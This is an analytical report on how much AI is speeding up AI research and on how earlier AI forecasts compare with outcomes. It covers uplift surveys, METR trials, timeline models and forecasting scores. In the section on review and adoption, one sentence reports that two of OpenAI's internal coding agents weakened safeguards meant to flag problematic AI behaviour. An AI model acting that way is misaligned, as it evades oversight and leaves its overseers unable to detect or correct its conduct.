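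A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can bring a milestone forward even if it eventually fades, because AI may take over research tasks for several years before the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain. Real laboratories also keep buying chips. For a forecast of the next year or two, the size of the current speedup matters more than whether it can last indefinitely.

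### How much research AI already does

In November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that runs models for users.

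OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent, and understate it if they now assign harder jobs of the same length.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counted 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values agent use at list prices, while success rates on the shorter tasks took seven months to double. Spending on agents is therefore a poor guide to how much research they get done.

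A question in OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If that is the most they would give up, 60% of the team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. However, the question was hypothetical, so this estimate relies on what researchers said they would do.

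In a March 2026 poll described in *When AI builds itself*, 130 Anthropic research employees gave a higher figure. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

The company also found that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used that figure to estimate the uplift to a researcher's whole job, with the formula

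M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M is the increase in code, g is the speedup in coding, U is the overall uplift, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other research work. If researchers originally spent half their time coding, U is 2.8 when σ is 1, and stays between 2.7 and 2.9 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. U varies much more with the share of time they originally spent coding, from 1.7 for a quarter to 4.8 for three-quarters. The calculation also uses the eightfold increase in code without adjustment, although Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

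### Trials with and without AI

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR (2025) had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%).

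That trial tested early-2025 AI tools with experts working in code they knew well, so it is weak evidence about today's speedup. It is better evidence about the accuracy of self-reports, because METR found that the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten who had returned from the first trial, an uplift of 1.2, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The interval around each estimate included zero. But 30–50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their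 recorded times unreliable.

A survey can reach people who would refuse such a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which adds little value if the project barely needed one. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents with the most extreme claims, and judged that both had exaggerated.

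Records of AI use have a different weakness because they cover only the tasks people chose to give the AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff, using an AI judge to guess how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, but the speedup of a whole job would be smaller.

A newer trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), did not require anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the trial compared two models, it shows how fast uplift is growing on one easily scored task, but not how large the uplift is over working without AI.

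These studies all measure a person's work, but a forecaster needs to know the effect on AI progress, which METR assessed at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration there. If progress has doubled in pace, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. But METR's estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other laboratories' models. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to an industry forecast.

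### From uplift to an Automated Coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project turned uplift into a date for the Automated Coder. Let u be today's coding uplift, d the doubling time of u − 1, and U the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so u − 1 is the gain from AI. The wait is

d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

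| What changes | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

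The 1.2x comes from the returning developers in METR's second trial, and the 4x comes from Anthropic's poll of its employees. If the employees always exaggerate the uplift by the same factor, the poll's estimate of today's uplift is too high, but the doubling time calculated from it is unaffected.

The doubling time is the hardest of the three to estimate. The AI Futures Project noted that in Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. It adjusted this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend. The surveys are weak evidence of a trend because, as METR points out, those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each.

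METR's own survey gives a slower rate. Its median respondent estimated an uplift in value of 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. The same people forecast only 2.5x for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months and would put the Automated Coder in late 2033. Their estimates covered all their work, not only coding, and few of them worked at a frontier laboratory. Still, the range of estimates shows how much the model depends on a number nobody has measured well.

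The model also assumes a constant doubling time. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the doubling time can shorten as AI automates more coding. By November, the group expected a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and by its own measurements it met its previous target, an automated research intern by September 2026.

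### Can more labor replace chips?

Many research ideas can only be tested with a large experiment, and a laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers would still have the same chips to run experiments on. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast takes the extreme version of this argument and assumes that only compute improves methods. Tadepalli's model leaves this constraint out, since the only compute it includes is what runs the AI researchers.

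Economists describe the dispute with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labor and experiment compute start out equally important, and that compute stays fixed while labor grows. With the standard formula for combining two inputs, research output rises by these factors:

| Elasticity | Twice the labor | Ten times the labor | Unlimited labor |
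|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 | No limit |

The four rows are almost the same at an uplift of about 2x, so we can hardly tell from present experience which one is right, but they differ greatly at the uplift an Automated Coder would bring. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from laboratories' past spending, and got opposite answers depending on whether they allowed for frontier experiments growing larger.

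Evidence from OpenAI suggests that compute is scarce. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI's median researcher would also give up 40% of headcount to keep coding agents but only 30% of compute, which suggests that compute is harder to lose.

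AI can also help laboratories get more work out of each chip. Anthropic gives every new model the same small training program and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. Still, a laboratory that halves the chip time each experiment needs can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

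Choosing better experiments would save chips too, but the evidence that AI can do this is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. In a second set of moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

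In another Anthropic test, AI agents designed every experiment in a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two people working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The most likely outcome is between the two extremes. Compute will probably limit the speedup well before AI supplies unlimited labor, but it does not seem to have prevented a speedup so far.

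### Review, approval and adoption

People can be a bottleneck as well. Anthropic says that as Claude wrote more code, human review became a new constraint. Under Amdahl's law, if the part of a job that doesn't speed up originally took a fraction q of the time, the whole job can go at most 1/q times as fast. Coding could therefore reach the 20x speedup in Kokotajlo's estimate only if review, approval and everything else that stays slow originally took no more than 5% of the time.

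A laboratory can use AI to review code written by AI, as Anthropic does for every proposed change. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. But removing people from the process is risky. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

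Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a broader version of this argument. They expect human and organizational change, more than AI capability, to set the pace of AI's effects. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. Their view is compatible with a fast feedback loop inside laboratories, because it mostly concerns what happens outside them. A hospital or government department would still have to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Anthropic similarly concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Forecasters who expect an Automated Coder a year earlier than before should therefore move their forecasts of its effects on employment forward by less than a year.

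### Adjusting the working-month date

If the whole frontier had sped up by a factor of 1.4 on the day METR published its November figure, the working-month milestone would move from mid-August to the start of June 2027. If progress had doubled in pace, it would move to early April. The main danger in adjusting the date this way is counting AI's help with research twice. The 131-day doubling time already covers many months in which AI did some of the research, and the newer figure of 110 days probably includes more of its help.

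The 110-day figure is a reasonable way to allow for the loop, since it relies on measured progress instead of an estimate of uplift. It gives a median of early July, and adding the five weeks allowed for deliberate slowdowns moves that back to about mid-August. The milestone is only two doublings away, so the loop has little time to build up, but the same uncertainty shifts the forecast for the Automated Coder by years.

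## Checking forecasts against what happened

It is too early to check the mid-August 2027 estimate for the working-month milestone, but the dates of many earlier AI forecasts have passed. The errors in those forecasts help show which kinds of questions forecasters answer well and which forecasters' dates need adjusting.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it happens. The Brier score measures how far off the probability was. If p is the probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the score over N questions is

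(1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is q but reports p can expect a score of

q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q · (1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. The last term remains even for a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right, because the events themselves are uncertain.

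Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Three of the questions were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the score is

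(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That score is slightly worse than always saying 50%, but three questions are too few to show much. If the three probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would still have been 0.23. If OpenAI had not changed its weapons rating, the same forecasts would have scored 0.12. The forecasters were also partly predicting how willing OpenAI would be to report a higher risk. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

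### One year ahead

On the survey's other seven questions, people predicted a number for the end of 2025. Some starting values rose while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
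| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

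The forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, the clearest miss. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected laboratories to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. The OSWorld forecast was almost 13 points too low against the corrected result. Epoch AI had described it as fairly close based on an earlier result of 66.3%.

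The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. The overall median was right partly because two errors offset each other. People who answered before o3 were about 30% too low, and people who answered afterward were about 10% too high.

The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the starting value included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' true total at the end of that year at around $6.4 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought the corrected total to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. The same forecasters expected public concern about AI to rise to more than three times the level it actually reached.

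Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of 906 usable ranges, 77% contained it, which suggests that these people judged their uncertainty well. But the figure was 87% for SWE-bench and only 58% for revenue. The ranges cover just seven outcomes, so they are a much weaker test than 906 ranges for different outcomes would be.

The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results did little to settle their disagreement about the longer term. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new edition for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so a full comparison must wait until January 2027.

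### Measuring reality against AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Slower progress than in the scenario would therefore not by itself show that their probabilities were wrong.

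Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the creators of the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated how fast each quantity had moved as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so 1 means exactly on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached it in October. That took six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace.

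Averaged by category, progress ran at 58–66% of the predicted pace, which the AI Futures Project summarized as roughly 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had mostly grown as predicted. The project preferred the lower figure because it was more uncertain about what a given amount of compute would achieve than about how much compute there would be.

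The time-horizon grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade for the published forecast because it is based on the graph readers saw.

The scenario also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Its most relevant mistake for forecasting competition was giving the top company a three-to-nine-month lead. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

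By August, the group had raised its grade to 70–90%. Lifland and colleagues had also removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the higher grade does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up. Their largest error was on public concern, which had not risen in the survey they were using. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects, which hadn't happened. Neither miss is much evidence about how fast AI itself is improving, so it makes sense to grade these predictions separately.

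In August, AI's speedup of research was graded well behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that it was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal came from new evidence about one company, with wide uncertainty, and it shows how little anyone knew about the speedup when they graded it in August.

### Two broader records

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It is too early to judge that forecast, but some of the predictions supporting it can now be checked. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that investment would rise enormously. He also predicted that open models would fade, which was wrong unless he meant only that the very best models would stay closed. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one.

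How accurate the essay's revenue forecast looks depends heavily on when it is checked. Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue reaching about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps $45 billion, so revenue looked well behind the forecast. By the end of July, Anthropic alone had about $65 billion.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record, covering 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as hits (48%), 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its forecasters did best on what AI companies would do, with 75% accuracy when partial hits count as half. They did worst on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each, though each of those categories had only four predictions. Many misses correctly predicted the direction of events but not the date. In 2018, for example, the forecasters predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an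 explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022.

A hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret because the predictions came without probabilities. It would be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely and poor if they were nearly certain. The report describes most of them as unlikely, but nobody can calculate a Brier score without a probability for each prediction.

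### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By its definition, these systems would, among other things, match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates in most fields, including mathematics and biology. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the company cited, also said that such a system could work on its own for days or weeks.

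In late 2025, an analysis from the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed a test of Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. The forecast would be clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do all or nearly all of any of three kinds of work: AI research, research that people can do remotely at most companies, or remote white-collar jobs. The analysis put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had given no probability, so the analysis assumed 50% for Anthropic. If the forecast proves false, the Brier score is 0.004 for the 6% estimate and 0.25 for the 50% estimate. If it comes true, the scores are 0.88 and 0.25.

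As of 5 December 2026, the forecast still has a few months to run, but its mathematical part has come true. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

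AI systems are much further from matching the forecast's description of autonomous work. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours, and METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An unreleased system could be better, and it would count because Anthropic wrote "emerge", which doesn't require a release. But on the public evidence, the forecast as a whole is likely to be wrong unless AI gets much better at autonomous work within months.

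Skeptics also underestimated some of the progress. Redwood's analysis extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached about that level in April, and METR's November estimate was about 40 hours. Someone can therefore be right that a bold forecast will fail and still underestimate how fast progress will be.

### Experts and superforecasters

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress, climate technology and global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

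| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a general exam | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The choice of scoring rule affects how much worse the superforecasters look. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score of 0.95 was fairly close to the experts' 0.84. The logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them more clearly, at 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. This rule gives a much heavier penalty for calling an event nearly impossible when it then happens, and it is useful when rare events matter most.

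Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the algorithm.

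The tournament's results also don't help decide whom to believe about catastrophe, because people who did well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about long-run risks than people who did badly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *Wave 2* (2025) asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In August and September 2025, the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

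OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 when the event happens. One such event doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, since a tenth of events given a 10% chance should happen. But the error was in the same direction as those of 2022.

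Even this outcome depends on how the question is worded. Some panelists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter and requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Alpöge's work with Claude may not count under those terms. In mid-2026 the median forecast on that question was December 2035, though only 17 people had contributed.

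AI systems quickly passed or nearly reached other panel forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on a hard programming benchmark, but GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. In a spring 2026 survey, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon measured by METR to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

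The forecasters have begun to adjust their estimates upward. The same experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing slightly more than half of the gap between the two groups.

Another early result concerns forecasting itself. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). By July the best AI systems had probably drawn level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The result was similar in a separate Metaculus contest,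 where ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.94), though four of the professionals beat every individual bot (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

### Which questions go wrong, and in which direction

Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead have been fairly good when forecasters knew the field and had a recent score to start from. Forecasts several years ahead have had larger errors, and have mostly underestimated progress. Many forecasters also seem to have greatly overestimated how long AI would take to do tasks it could not yet do. The Olympiad and Millennium questions both fit this pattern.

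Forecasts of complete automation have tended to be too early. Complete automation requires AI to do many things well at once, including work that is hard to check, so one persistent weakness can delay it. *AI 2027* and Anthropic's forecast were both more accurate about coding, mathematics and revenue than about everything else they described. Forecasts that depend on the public or on governments have been even less accurate.

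*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares different groups' AI forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Todd also predicted slower progress than occurred.

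A reader could use that range as a rough correction. If a chief executive said today that a system with a one-month time horizon was six months away, the correction would put it between June 2027 and June 2028. The METR trend doesn't need this correction because it isn't based on anyone's opinion, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to expect that experts could improve on the trend. However, Todd's correction comes from a period of unusually fast progress, and in a slower period the same executives would have looked much too optimistic.

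Forecasts based on past trends have also been both too high and too low. The growth in compute that OpenAI described in 2018 soon slowed, while progress passed the plateau that a fitted sigmoid had predicted. Announced projects such as Grok 5 were delayed even as the state of the art advanced. Forecasters as a group can therefore look too bold or too cautious, depending on which forecasts are counted.

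### Why track records mislead

Famous forecasts are a biased sample. If 100 people each make a different, independent prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. Those who succeed may become known for foresight, while most people forget the rest. Selection can also make forecasters look worse than they are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September came true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People probably remember such predictions because they were extreme.

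Many forecasters also grade themselves. State of AI Report (2026) counted as correct its own prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, because Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for web development. The report acknowledges that this was not an overall lead. Eli Lifland helped write and grade *AI 2027*, and made the final decisions about outcomes in the AI Digest survey. Lifland published the individual grades and stayed anonymous on the survey's leaderboard, which lets others check the work and reduces the conflict of interest. It would be better for someone else to set the grading rules before the outcomes are known.

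A forecaster can also report a number that measures something other than the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented 23% as experts' chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. A panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose it while thinking the scenario very unlikely. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its summary after readers objected.

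The hardest problem to fix is that history happens only once. Faster progress in 2025 would have raised benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons together, so a forecaster who was right about one would probably have been right about the others. If n predictions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of one half, the 15 graded predictions from *AI 2027* are worth about two. A thousand more predictions about the same year would not help much, because at that correlation the total can never exceed two. Forecasters would learn more from grading a few predictions in each of many different years, but AI has changed so much that the older years may no longer be a good guide.
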